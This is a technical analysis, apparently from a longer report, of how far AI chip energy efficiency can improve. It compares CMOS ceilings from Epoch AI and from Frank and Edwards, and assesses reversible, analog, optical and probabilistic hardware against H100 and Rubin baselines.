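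Combining Frank's energy per switch with the Epoch AI model's switch count gives a ceiling below what the H100 already achieves. If each of the model's 300 switches used 0.2 femtojoules, one 4-bit operation would use 60 femtojoules, and the ceiling would be 1.7 × 10¹³ operations per joule. At 16 bits, the ceiling would be about 10¹² operations per joule, or three quarters of what the H100 achieves.

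The calculation wrongly implies that the H100 exceeds a physical limit because it multiplies the energy per node by the number of transistors per operation, 300. The 0.2 femtojoules already covers a whole node, including its wire and about six transistors. Dividing 300 by six gives 50 nodes per operation and a ceiling of about 4.5 times the H100's efficiency.

The H100 serves as a common starting point and uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation. If 10% of its 148,000 transistors per operation switch, each switch accounts for about 48 attojoules (1 attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), including the energy used by wires and everything else on the chip. Frank's figure for today's nodes, about 0.4 femtojoules divided among six transistors, gives a similar 67 attojoules. The next table applies his factors of 2 and 8 to the H100's value and divides its switch count by 16 to match a 4-bit operation.

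| | Energy per switched transistor | Switches per 4-bit operation | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 48 aJ | 925 | 1x |
| Frank and Edwards, end of roadmap | 24 aJ | 925 | 2x |
| Frank and Edwards, thermal noise | 6 aJ | 925 | 8x |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.7 aJ | 300 | 207x |

A factor of about three in the 25-fold gap comes from assuming that future chips will need fewer switches per operation. Frank and Edwards calculate the energy of a signal and don't consider chip design, so this part of the gap isn't a disagreement about physics. They apply their limit to whole operations only when comparing them with the brain, and suggest there that the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic is close to the 29 femtojoules they estimate for one firing of a synapse. That would hold only if the number of switches per operation stayed about the same.

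The remaining factor of about eight is a real disagreement about the energy of each switch. Measurements of capacitance support Frank's estimate. The midpoints of the Epoch AI ranges imply a combined capacitance of about 6 attofarads for a transistor and its wire. Murphy and colleagues cite about 50 attofarads as the lowest value for a modern transistor, and Freitas and colleagues report at least 300 for circuits made in the latest processes.

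Designers could avoid some of this overhead by using narrower transistors in slower chips, since the 10x to 20x for wide transistors applies to the fastest logic. Frank's figures are the better guide to chips that run at today's speeds, but much slower chips may be able to achieve part of the additional headroom in the Epoch AI estimate.

### Lower voltages

Lowering the voltage provides the largest single saving in the Epoch AI model. Going from 1 volt, which Ho and colleagues use for the H100, to the midpoint of 0.245 volts cuts the energy of charging a wire 17-fold. By coincidence, Frank and Edwards also calculated the energy of a conventional node at 0.245 volts.

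| Conventional CMOS, from Frank and Edwards | Energy per node | Gain over 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, standard voltage | about 490 aJ | 1x |
| 2037, standard voltage | 240 aJ | 2x |
| 2037, 0.245 volts | 40 aJ | 12x |
| 2037, best voltage for a very slow chip | 9.8 aJ | 50x |

This is why their slides also give a range of "2–12×" for the improvement left by the end of the roadmap. If engineers achieved the 12× and also cut the number of switches per operation threefold, as Ho and colleagues expect, the total improvement would be about 37×, just below the one-standard-deviation range in the Epoch AI model.

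The 50x figure requires a supply of about 0.12 volts, judging by how energy scales with voltage. It also assumes that thermal noise causes no trouble and that each die uses only 0.01 watts, compared with 700 watts for an H100. Matching the H100's throughput would take an enormous amount of silicon, which the Epoch AI formula doesn't show because it has no term for speed.

Ho and colleagues argue that leakage is negligible by combining a 0.1-volt supply with a leakage current of at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ amperes per transistor, but such a chip could be very slow. At 0.1 volts, a transistor that is on carries at most 46 times as much current as one that is off, so charging even 6 attofarads would take roughly 4 microseconds, almost 8,000 times as long as one clock cycle on the H100. Designers could speed up the chip by accepting more leakage, but then leakage would no longer be negligible.

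Ho and colleagues cite other work that supports higher voltages. The theoretical minimum for a working CMOS gate is 36 millivolts, but one study found that a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and leak for longer. Another analysis put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to control leakage and 0.3 volts to deliver enough current. The midpoint of 0.245 volts is plausible for saving energy but too low for a fast chip.

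A result from November 2026 makes very low voltages look more feasible. Manufactured transistors vary slightly, and at low voltage this variation can stop a gate from restoring a weakened signal. Engineers had assumed that one such gate would ruin a whole circuit. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, simulated two kinds of adder and two kinds of multiplier and found that this is wrong. At low voltage, a faulty gate only weakens the signal a little more, and the next healthy gate can restore it. The circuit fails only if several neighbouring gates are faulty:

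P_f ≈ c × N × P_g^k

P_f is the chance that the circuit fails, N is its number of gates, P_g is the chance that one gate is faulty, and c is about one half. The exponent k is the number of faulty gates needed to make the circuit fail, which rises as the voltage falls and reaches about 8 at 84 millivolts. With k = 8, 10,000 gates and one gate in 100 faulty, the chance of failure would be about 5 in 10¹³. If a single faulty gate were enough to break the circuit, it would almost certainly fail.

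McCourt and colleagues calculate that a circuit for multiplying a matrix by a vector could work at three to five times the thermal voltage, or about 0.08 to 0.13 volts. They estimate that such chips could cut the energy of running AI models by 10x to 100x. This is roughly consistent with energy scaling as the square of the voltage, since lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to that range would then cut energy by 30x to 80x.

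The result supports the low end of the voltage range in the Epoch AI model, but only for static failures, in which a circuit settles at the wrong output because its transistors are mismatched. The simulations don't include thermal noise or speed. McCourt and colleagues propose error-correcting codes for random errors and circuits divided into many small stages, like an assembly line, to limit leakage. They acknowledge that a full chip still needs considerable work. Manufacturing would also have to be precise. By their formula, one gate in 100 is faulty at 129 millivolts if the transistors' threshold voltages have a combined spread of about 29 millivolts. For the same fault rate at 84 millivolts, the spread must be only about 8 millivolts.

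If the error correction works, Frank's thermal-noise limit would matter less for AI than for general computing. A neural network can tolerate an occasional small error, and matrix multiplication has a regular structure that makes errors detectable with little extra computation. The work has a commercial connection through McCourt, who is also a corresponding author of the paper by Freitas and colleagues, which came from Extropic, a company designing computers that use thermal noise.

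### Shorter wires

Wires account for much of the remaining difference. The table compares the values that Ho and colleagues use or imply for the H100 with their midpoints for an ideal chip.

| Quantity | H100 | Ideal chip | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1 V | 0.245 V | 17x |
| Average wire length | 240 nm | 49 nm | 4.9x |
| Capacitance per centimetre | 2 pF | 0.63 pF | 3.2x |
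| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 925 | 300 | 3.1x |

Together, these changes would reduce the energy used by wires about 800-fold. Including the energy used to switch transistors halves that gain, and the sampling roughly halves it again, to 207-fold.

The wire length of 240 nm comes from the H100's power consumption. Ho and colleagues assume that the whole 700 watts goes into charging wires, one for each transistor that switches, and calculate how long the wires must be. (They print the number of transistors as 8 × 10¹¹ instead of 8 × 10¹⁰, but their answer follows from the correct number.)

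Two problems with this calculation roughly cancel. First, it uses 1 volt, although the paper elsewhere gives today's voltage as about 0.7. At 0.7 volts, the wires would have to be 490 nm long to use the same power. Second, it assumes wires use all of the power, but the paper cites a 2004 study in which they used about half of the switching energy. If the same share applied to the H100, the length would return to about 240 nm.

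The values for the ideal chip are harder to defend. A wire length of 49 nm implies a gate pitch of about 10 nm, but the roadmap projects a decrease only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. The shortest wire length in the range is based on a gate 0.5 nm long, about the width of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal. Murphy and colleagues note that at gate lengths of a few nanometres, electrons start to tunnel directly through a transistor that should be off.

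The 2022 roadmap expects no reduction in capacitance per centimetre over the next 15 years. Ho and colleagues write that better insulating materials are unlikely to reduce it by more than 4x, but their range allows a 10x reduction. With every parameter at the most optimistic end of its range, a wire would hold a sixth of the charge of one electron. The ranges therefore include combinations no engineer could build, though few samples come near that extreme.

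With the roadmap's values, the wire formula gives a saving of 1.7x, close to the 2x that Frank and Edwards find on the same roadmap. The 1.7x comes from reducing the voltage from 0.7 to 0.6 volts and shortening wires in proportion to the gate pitch, with no change in capacitance per centimetre or in the number of wires. The formula is therefore sound, and almost all of the extra headroom comes from assuming that voltage, wire length and capacitance will eventually improve far beyond the roadmap.

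### An arithmetic unit compared with a whole chip

The two figures behind the 207x ratio also cover different parts of the system. The ceiling covers mainly the wires and transistors of an arithmetic unit, with some allowance for control circuits. The H100's 700 watts also supply its caches, external memory and the links that carry data between them.

Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules for a present-day 16-bit operation, and their ceiling implies 3.4 femtojoules, which is a ratio of 44x instead of 207x. The 520 femtojoules that *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses for an H100 operation would give about 150x. Either way, some of the 207x comes from leaving out data movement, but how much depends on which measurement of arithmetic is right.

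Even if a chip with an ideal arithmetic unit and the H100's external memory used each 16-bit number it read in 1,000 operations, the reads would add 187 femtojoules per operation, 55 times as much energy as the arithmetic. This chip would be only 3.7 times as efficient as the H100. Reaching 207 times would require a similar improvement in memory, or far more reuse of each number.

The H100 baseline also somewhat understates the chip's efficiency. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the H100 did the most work per joule when limited to 300 or 400 watts, depending on the task. Power rises faster than speed at the top of a chip's range, so there is less headroom above the H100's most efficient setting than above its 700-watt rating.

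### How later work uses the Epoch AI ceiling

Researchers still rely on the 2023 estimate, sometimes to support much larger claims. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, combines that estimate, unchanged, with the price of energy to estimate the maximum computation per dollar. The model starts at 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar, based on the H100, and allows a maximum of 10²³. A 207x limit on energy efficiency becomes a 100,000x limit on cost-effectiveness because hardware now costs far more than the electricity it uses, and the model allows hardware costs to fall too. The model allows two orders of magnitude either way, for a range of 1,000x to 10,000,000x.

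*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues, along with a 2019 source, for a CMOS floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation, but Ho and colleagues' Epoch AI model gives 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. A floor of 100 femtojoules would leave room for only about a 7x improvement over the H100, which is close to Frank's 8x but about a thirtieth of what Ho and colleagues calculated.

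## Tests and projections for hardware beyond conventional CMOS

The CMOS ceilings apply to digital chips that use electronic charge and turn their switching energy into heat. Hardware that works differently could exceed them, so an estimate of headroom depends on how much improvement it assumes from technologies that nobody sells yet. In the slides by Frank and Edwards, switching energy improves by 2x between 2022 and 2037 without reversible computing and by almost 5,000x with it.

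### New devices compared with CMOS

IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* (2023), the IRDS chapter on possible successors to CMOS, contains the broadest comparison of new devices. It summarises benchmarks by the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which estimated how much time and energy various devices would need for the same task. The baseline was 5 nm CMOS as engineers then projected it. Most of the new devices existed only in simulations.

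The benchmarks plot energy against delay because most circuits can save energy by running more slowly. The energy-delay product multiplies the two, and a lower value is better. One test circuit is a simplified 32-bit arithmetic logic unit, the part of a processor that adds and compares integers. Another is a cellular neural network, a grid of simple cells that exchange signals with their neighbours until the grid settles on a stored pattern.

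| Device | 32-bit arithmetic unit | Cellular neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling transistors | Slightly better energy-delay product than CMOS | Much better than CMOS |
| Spintronic devices, which use magnetism | Slower than CMOS, with no energy saving | Far more competitive |

Most of the other devices were worse than CMOS at integer arithmetic in energy, delay or both. Tunnelling transistors do well because their electrons pass through the energy barrier instead of relying on heat to get over it. They therefore avoid the minimum of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current and can switch at a lower voltage.

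Spintronic devices do badly at integer arithmetic because they have to imitate logic gates that suit CMOS, and magnetic signals often travel slowly. In a neural network, though, a single magnetic device can add up its inputs over time, much as a neuron does, so the ranking depends on the task. A cellular neural network is very different from a language model, which spends most of its time multiplying large matrices, so the second test is weak evidence of whether magnetic devices could replace GPUs.

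IEEE concludes that none of these devices is likely to replace CMOS entirely, though some could work as accelerators beside it. A non-CMOS accelerator would probably need to be ten times better than a CMOS version to be worth adopting. This test is also sensible for more ambitious proposals, since the gains from a new technology have to justify the cost of new factories, software and design tools.

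### How reversible CMOS saves energy

Reversible CMOS uses ordinary transistors but changes how they receive power. A conventional gate wastes energy because it suddenly connects a capacitance to a supply at a different voltage. In adiabatic logic, the supply voltage rises gradually, so the voltage across the transistor stays small. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V over a time T takes a steady current of CV/T. If the transistor has resistance R, the heat released is

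E = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

A conventional gate loses ½CV² per transition, however slowly its input changes. An adiabatic circuit loses less by raising its supply voltage gradually. The loss is a fifth as large if the ramp lasts ten times RC, and a fiftieth if it lasts a hundred times RC. The supply voltage then falls gradually, which returns the charge to the supply. A resonator, in which energy swings between an inductor and the chip's capacitance, can store the energy until the next cycle.

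Slowing an adiabatic circuit eventually stops saving energy because its transistors leak for longer. In *RENESIS*, a paper about a design tool for these circuits, Thornton (2026) writes the total loss as the sum of a ramp loss that falls with the ramp time T, a leakage loss that rises with T, and a fixed loss from imperfect circuits. The total is lowest when the ramp and leakage losses are equal. Cutting the leakage rate to a quarter would halve this minimum, excluding the fixed loss.

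The logic also has to be reversible, because returning a node's charge to the supply requires a path that depends on the node's value. If the circuit has already erased the information that determines that path, it can't recover the charge, and the energy becomes heat. Thornton points out that each such erasure dissipates the full switching energy, which is vastly more than the Landauer limit.

### The simulated 400x gain

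Frank and Edwards simulated generic logic gates at six points on the industry roadmap from 2022 to 2037. For each power limit, they looked for the voltage, speed and density of active gates that gave the most switching events per second. Their best adiabatic node loses about 0.1 attojoules per switching event at 0.245 volts. Conventional CMOS loses about 400 times as much at the same voltage, 100 times as much at its own most efficient voltage and 2,400 times as much at the standard voltage. The 100x figure is the fairest comparison because each technology runs at the voltage that suits it, although the conventional gates would then be more exposed to thermal noise.

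All three figures are for a die that uses 0.01 watts. In adiabatic logic, the energy per switching event rises in proportion to speed, so doubling the speed takes four times the power, compared with twice the power for a conventional chip at a fixed voltage. The adiabatic advantage is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of power density. At standard voltages, Frank and Edwards found a gain of up to 21x at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. An H100 dissipates about 83 watts per square centimetre, which is about 460 times as much, and the square root of 460 is about 21. By this rule, the adiabatic gates would have no advantage at the H100's power density.

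The simulations also leave out leakage through transistor gates and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. Thornton explains that most adiabatic designs carry each signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. These designs also charge every node in every cycle, even if its value stays the same. If only 10% of nodes in a conventional circuit switch each cycle, the adiabatic version moves roughly ten times as much charge and would have to recover about 90% of the energy to break even. The overhead is smaller for circuits that are always busy, such as matrix units, and Thornton expects adiabatic logic to suit repetitive calculations best.

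Thermal noise could reduce the gain further. The best simulated result has a channel energy of about 27 kT, below the 40 to 80 kT at which Frank expects noise to become significant in a minimum-width transistor. Adiabatic logic can recover the signal energy, but the signal must still be large enough to stand out from the noise.

Other simulations give very different gains. Sandia National Laboratories reports raw efficiency gains of up to 1,000x in its own 180 nm process, while *Adiabatic CMOS* (Hänninen, Snider and Lent, 2014) found about 10x using a pessimistic model of 32 nm transistors. An older process can look better because its transistors leak less, so its circuits can keep saving energy as they run more slowly.

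Newer studies focus more on the losses that an ideal model misses. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated one family of adiabatic circuits in a TSMC process. At 3 GHz, replacing the ideal supply with a realistic one changed the energy of the simplest gate by no more than 2%. But the simulations revealed three kinds of loss inside the logic, which a better power supply can't fix. In one of these, which earlier work had missed, a gate charges its output unnecessarily.

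### Measured energy recovery

Vaire Computing measured the energy use of a physical chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times report, gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, while simulations had predicted 2.

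The recovery factor is the energy that the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy it loses as heat, as Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines it. The share of energy saved is one minus the inverse of this factor. For the adder, that is 29%, which agrees with the figure in Science News. For the capacitors it is 44%. (A heading in the Quantum Zeitgeist article turns 1.77 into "177 fold", which overstates the result a hundredfold.)

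Even 1.41x may overstate the adder's advantage over a good conventional design. Quantum Zeitgeist describes a comparison with a standard square-wave driver, but a conventional adder could also use fewer transistors and charge fewer nodes. But this was a first attempt on an old 22 nm process, and Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the team had focused on the resonator and deliberately kept the logic simple. Vaire intends its second chip to compete on power, performance and area. It eventually aims for a gain of nearly 4,000x, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*.

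The resonator may be the hardest part to improve. In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips, none of which led to a commercial product, and he blames the inductors. An inductor's quality factor, Q, compares the energy it stores with the energy it loses in each cycle. For a 100-watt, one-square-centimetre chip running at 1 GHz, he calculates that on-chip copper inductors would have a Q of 6 or 13, depending on their shape. He treats these values as the maximum gains in efficiency, even if nothing else lost energy.

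Frank and Edwards are more optimistic. Their simulated resonator reaches a Q of about 3,000, but they used a simple model of the load and had not yet built a prototype or integrated it with a chip. The disagreement matters because a maximum of 13x would make the 400x gain in the logic almost irrelevant.

Superconducting inductors would avoid the resistance of copper but must be kept very cold. DeBenedictis estimates that converting an NVIDIA B200 would take hundreds of layers of superconducting material. Moving one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature takes at least 74 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several times more. A chip at 4 kelvin would therefore have to be at least 75 times more efficient to break even. DeBenedictis thinks the control chips of quantum computers would be a better first use, because they already operate at about that temperature.

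The other major drawback is lower speed. By the formula for ramp losses, halving the clock speed cuts power to a quarter and energy per operation to half, although Earley told FirstPrinciples, a science website, that it cuts energy to a quarter. Two chips at half speed would then match the original throughput with half the power. Cutting power by a factor of 100 this way would take about 100 times as many chips.

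At present prices, buying a second GPU to halve the electricity bill would make no sense. An H100 running at 700 watts for five years uses about 31 megawatt-hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the GPU itself sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Stacking many layers of cool-running logic could change this, but only if each layer were cheap to make.

### Analog computing in memory

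Analog in-memory computing avoids moving a model's weights by doing the arithmetic where they are stored. Each memory cell holds a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. Cells in the same column share a wire, so their currents add up. A grid of 256 by 256 cells therefore performs 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions in one step.

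The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert the inputs to voltages and the output currents back to numbers. These converters can use more energy than the grid. Larger grids use less conversion energy per multiplication, because each output conversion covers a whole column of multiplications. But longer columns have more wire resistance, which distorts the result.

Noise limits the precision of analog computation, and each additional bit requires halving the noise relative to the signal. When thermal noise is the limit, this takes four times the energy, because the noise voltage on a capacitor falls only with the square root of its capacitance. Adding up 256 products of two 4-bit numbers exactly can take 16 bits. Under this rule, a converter that keeps only 8 of those bits needs about 65,000 times less energy, but it loses information that most software needs and neural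 networks can often do without.

In 2023, IBM described a 64-core analog chip whose efficiency depended heavily on precision. The chip stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose resistance depends on how its atoms are arranged. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, it reached 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its low-precision mode and 2.48 trillion in its high-precision mode. The H100 peaks at 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule and Rubin at about 7.6 trillion. The IBM chip used a much older 14 nm process, so the technology has room to improve, but the chip's high-precision mode was less efficient than the H100, which was already on sale.

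Its capacity is also small. The 64 cores hold about 4 million weights in total, so a language model with 70 billion weights would need almost 17,000 such chips. Denser memory would reduce that number. Loading the weights in parts would too, but it would bring back the data movement the design is supposed to avoid.

The projected gains are far larger than the measured ones. Nathan Leroux and colleagues at the Jülich research centre estimated in 2025 that analog memory could cut the energy of attention by up to 10,000x compared with a GPU. The estimate covers only attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with earlier ones, and not the whole model. If attention used 20% of a model's energy, eliminating that use would make the model only 1.25 times as efficient.

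Engineers can also combine analog arrays with energy recovery by driving the input lines with a resonator, although the converters would still need their own power.

### Optical computing

An optical processor represents numbers by the strength of light. Modulators, which work like adjustable filters, multiply the incoming light by the weights, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Multiplying with light doesn't require charging a wire each time, so most of the energy goes into producing the light and converting signals between light and electronics.

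Large matrices are much more efficient because multiplying a list of N numbers by an N-by-N matrix takes about 2N² operations but only N input conversions and N output conversions. The next table assumes that each pair of conversions takes 2 picojoules.

| Matrix width | Operations for each pair of conversions | Conversion energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 62.5 fJ |
| 128 | 256 | 7.8 fJ |
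| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1.0 fJ |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.1 fJ |

Rubin uses about 130 femtojoules per 8-bit operation, counting the whole GPU package. On conversion energy alone, the narrowest optical processor in the table would be twice as efficient as Rubin, and the widest about 1,000 times as efficient. The light needed per multiplication also falls as the matrix grows, because a detector needs the same number of photons to measure a sum with a given precision whether the sum has 100 terms or 10,000.

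Maxwell Anderson, Peter McMahon and colleagues at Cornell University applied this reasoning to language models in 2023. They estimated that large, well-engineered optical hardware could be 100 times more efficient than digital chips on the largest models of the time. The gain could exceed 8,000 times for models with a quadrillion weights running on correspondingly large optical hardware. Their digital baseline was 300 femtojoules for one multiplication plus one addition. Rubin needs about 260 femtojoules at 8 bits, so the baseline is still reasonable at that precision, but it needs only about 130 at 4 bits.

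Wide optical processors are hard to build because optical components can't be made as small as transistors. They have to guide light with a wavelength of about a micrometre. If each component were 50 micrometres wide, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 would be about 5 centimetres across, much larger than an ordinary chip. A smaller grid can process a large matrix in pieces, but it has to convert the inputs and partial results for every piece, so the energy per operation stops falling as the matrix grows.

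In 2025 the company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran standard AI models, including BERT. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format whose numbers share exponents, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, roughly the same as the 2020 A100 and less than half of Blackwell's 16-bit figure. Light accounted for only 2% of the power, so making the optical part more efficient would barely improve overall efficiency unless the electronics improved too.

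Tasks that reuse the same weights many times are a better match. *Optical diffusion models for image generation* makes this case for diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many similar steps. The paper compares them with Bitcoin mining, where chips built for one repeated calculation brought large savings. A processor with fixed weights could avoid reloading them, but it would become obsolete when a better model appeared.

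### Probabilistic hardware and the 10,000x claim

Conventional chips spend energy to suppress randomness, and AI software then often adds random numbers back in. Probabilistic hardware tries to use the randomness of physical circuits directly. Its basic component is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which fluctuates between 0 and 1. Its inputs set the chance of each value:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

Here h is a weighted sum of signals from other p-bits. When h is zero, both values are equally likely, and when h is 3, the p-bit is 1 about 95% of the time. The chip repeatedly updates each p-bit according to its neighbours. After enough updates, the network produces patterns with probabilities that depend on the weights, so the hardware samples without calculating every probability. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that this makes such chips well suited to sampling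 and diffusion models.

The best-known energy claim comes from Extropic. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) proposes an all-transistor chip that would generate images through a series of noise-removing steps. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that the chip would use about 10,000 times less energy per sample than a GPU, at similar quality on a simple image benchmark.

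The 10,000x gain is an estimate for a chip that doesn't exist yet. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) attributes a range of 10,000x to 1,000,000x to simulations, and its own example programs ran in software. But *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) describes the 10,000x gain as already achieved on Extropic's fabricated hardware. It also gives a theoretical gain of about 10,000,000x for its own design. Anyone who collects these figures from later papers could easily mistake a simulated result for a measurement.

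The benchmark, Fashion-MNIST, consists of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. In the version used here, every pixel is either black or white, so an image contains 784 bits. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 32,000 times as many. Success on the small images doesn't show that the method would work on large ones, and language modelling is a different kind of problem.

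Larger models may also need connections that are hard to build. P-bits work most efficiently when each connects only to its neighbours, but image generators often use links between distant parts of the network. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* reports that removing these links worsened a standard measure of image quality by more than 30 points. If everything were connected directly, the number of wires would grow with the square of the number of variables, reaching around 100 million for 10,000 variables. The paper proposes a way to avoid this wiring and tests it on data from a trained image model, but the energy gain is still theoretical.

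Comparing the probabilistic chip with a GPU also makes the gain look larger, because a GPU carries circuits and memory for models far larger than this task needs. A small digital chip designed for the same images would be a fairer comparison. Dally's 4-bit test chip, for example, performed almost 70 times as many operations per joule as the H100 does at 16 bits. If a digital chip could gain a similar factor on this task, the probabilistic chip's advantage would shrink from 10,000x to about 150x. That would still be impressive, but the new physics would account for much less of the 10,000x gain.

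Hardware tests have so far focused on getting the components to work. Extropic's X0 test chip supplied random bits for two standard sampling methods, and the results agreed with those from software-generated random numbers. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) describes CN101, a thermodynamic chip made by Normal Computing. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (October 2026) describes a computer whose variables can take a continuous range of values instead of just 0 and 1.

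A hybrid system could be useful sooner. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) splits a diffusion model into a neural network that runs on a GPU and a sampling step that runs on p-bits. Engineers can already build p-bits on FPGAs, but the larger projected gains depend on tiny magnetic devices. The total saving depends on the sampling step's share of the energy. If the neural network used 95%, eliminating the sampling step's energy use would save only 5%, although better sampling might also reduce the number of steps.

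### How much credit to give

How an estimate treats untried hardware can change the result more than any disagreement about transistors. The table starts from the 2x improvement that Frank and Edwards find on the roadmap for conventional CMOS and adds different assumed gains from energy recovery.

| Credit for reversible CMOS | Improvement over 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | 2x |
| The 1.41x measured on Vaire's adder | 2.9x |
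| The 13x limit for copper inductors | 27x |
| The full simulated gain at very low power | about 5,000x |

The middle rows are only illustrations because they combine results from different circuits. The range is still wider than the gap between the 8x and 207x ceilings for conventional CMOS.

Chipmakers use roadmaps to plan equipment and products, and they can't order a machine for a process that nobody has worked out, so it is reasonable for roadmaps to leave out new devices until factories can make them. Simulations of new devices also tend to omit parts that later cause problems. Vaire's simulations predicted a recovery factor of 2 for a circuit that reached at most 1.77, and the electronics in Lightmatter's processor used almost all the power. DeBenedictis describes a funding cycle in which each reversible computing project treats the last one's problems as acceptable risks and then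 ends with another test chip. Because about a dozen such chips have already been made, forecasters should want strong evidence before assuming that the next one will lead to a product.

The argument for giving hardware beyond conventional CMOS full credit is that a ceiling that excludes physically possible devices is a limit on one technology and can't show that computing itself must stop there. Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, argues that conventional logic is approaching hard thermodynamic limits and that reversible computing is the only future for general digital computing. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, researchers have removed many of the apparent barriers and need to start early if the technology is to be ready in time. Past progress supports some of this optimism, since supercomputers gained about as much from new architectures as from better transistors.

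If an estimate fully counts reversible computing, it may have no fixed ceiling on operations per joule, because physics sets no minimum energy for a reversible operation. Greater efficiency would take more and more time and silicon. Forethought's millionfold figure relies on the Landauer limit, so it isn't a ceiling for reversible logic. A useful limit would have to specify a speed and a cost as well as a technology.

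I would be wrong to treat these views as equally good for every purpose.

The evidence favours giving hardware beyond conventional CMOS little credit in a forecast to 2035, because the best complete systems built so far are at most modestly better than GPUs and often worse. Leaving reversible logic out of a claim about what computing can ever achieve needs a justification, and the lack of a product today isn't enough.

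When an estimate gives partial credit to an uncertain technology, the result depends on how the forecaster averages. Suppose reversible CMOS has a 10% chance of delivering the full 5,000x and a 90% chance of adding nothing to the roadmap's 2x. The arithmetic mean is about 500x, the geometric mean is 4.4x, and the median is 2x. Because the same belief can produce all three figures, an estimate that gives partial credit should state the probability and the size of the gain separately.

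## The estimates restated on one basis

The published estimates use different units, chips and number formats, so comparing their headline ratios directly is misleading. About half of them convert reasonably well to dense 4-bit operations per joule, where "dense" means without sparsity and the energy covers the whole chip. Four bits is convenient because Ho and colleagues calculated their CMOS ceiling at that precision.

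### One ceiling at three exchange rates

Numerical precision alone can change an estimate of headroom by a factor of 16. The ceiling in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, while the H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, so comparing the two figures requires a conversion factor between FP4 and FP16 operations.

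| One FP16 operation counts as | Ceiling in FP16 operations per joule | Headroom above the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 FP4 operations (quadratic) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 200x |
| 4 FP4 operations (linear) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 840x |
| 1 FP4 operation (no conversion) | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 3,400x |

The quadratic rate reflects how multiplier circuits grow with bit width, and the linear rate reflects how much data a chip has to store and move. Without the conversion, the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic counts as progress. That is fair for a company that still runs its models at 16 bits and plans to switch, but the company can make that gain only once.

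Even under the quadratic rule, the headroom depends on the precision used. At 8 bits, the ceiling becomes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and the H100 reaches 2.8 × 10¹², so the headroom is about 415x. This is twice the 16-bit result because the H100 only doubles its speed when it moves from 16 to 8 bits, while under the quadratic rule, the energy per operation would fall fourfold.

Precision also affects ceilings that don't depend on any baseline chip. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, chips at the ceiling could perform about 10³⁵ operations in a year at 16-bit precision if they used as much energy as the world did in 2021. Under the quadratic rule, they could perform 16 times as many at 4-bit precision.

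### The 2026 baseline

NVIDIA's Rubin is the most practical baseline for 2026. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists the same dense peak rates given earlier, including 35 quadrillion operations per second at FP4, but marks all its figures as preliminary. NVIDIA's product page lists the same arithmetic rates but a lower memory bandwidth, 19.2 terabytes per second instead of 22. If the lower figure is right, a program limited mainly by memory bandwidth would run up to 13% slower than the datasheet implies, but the chip's peak operations per joule would not change.

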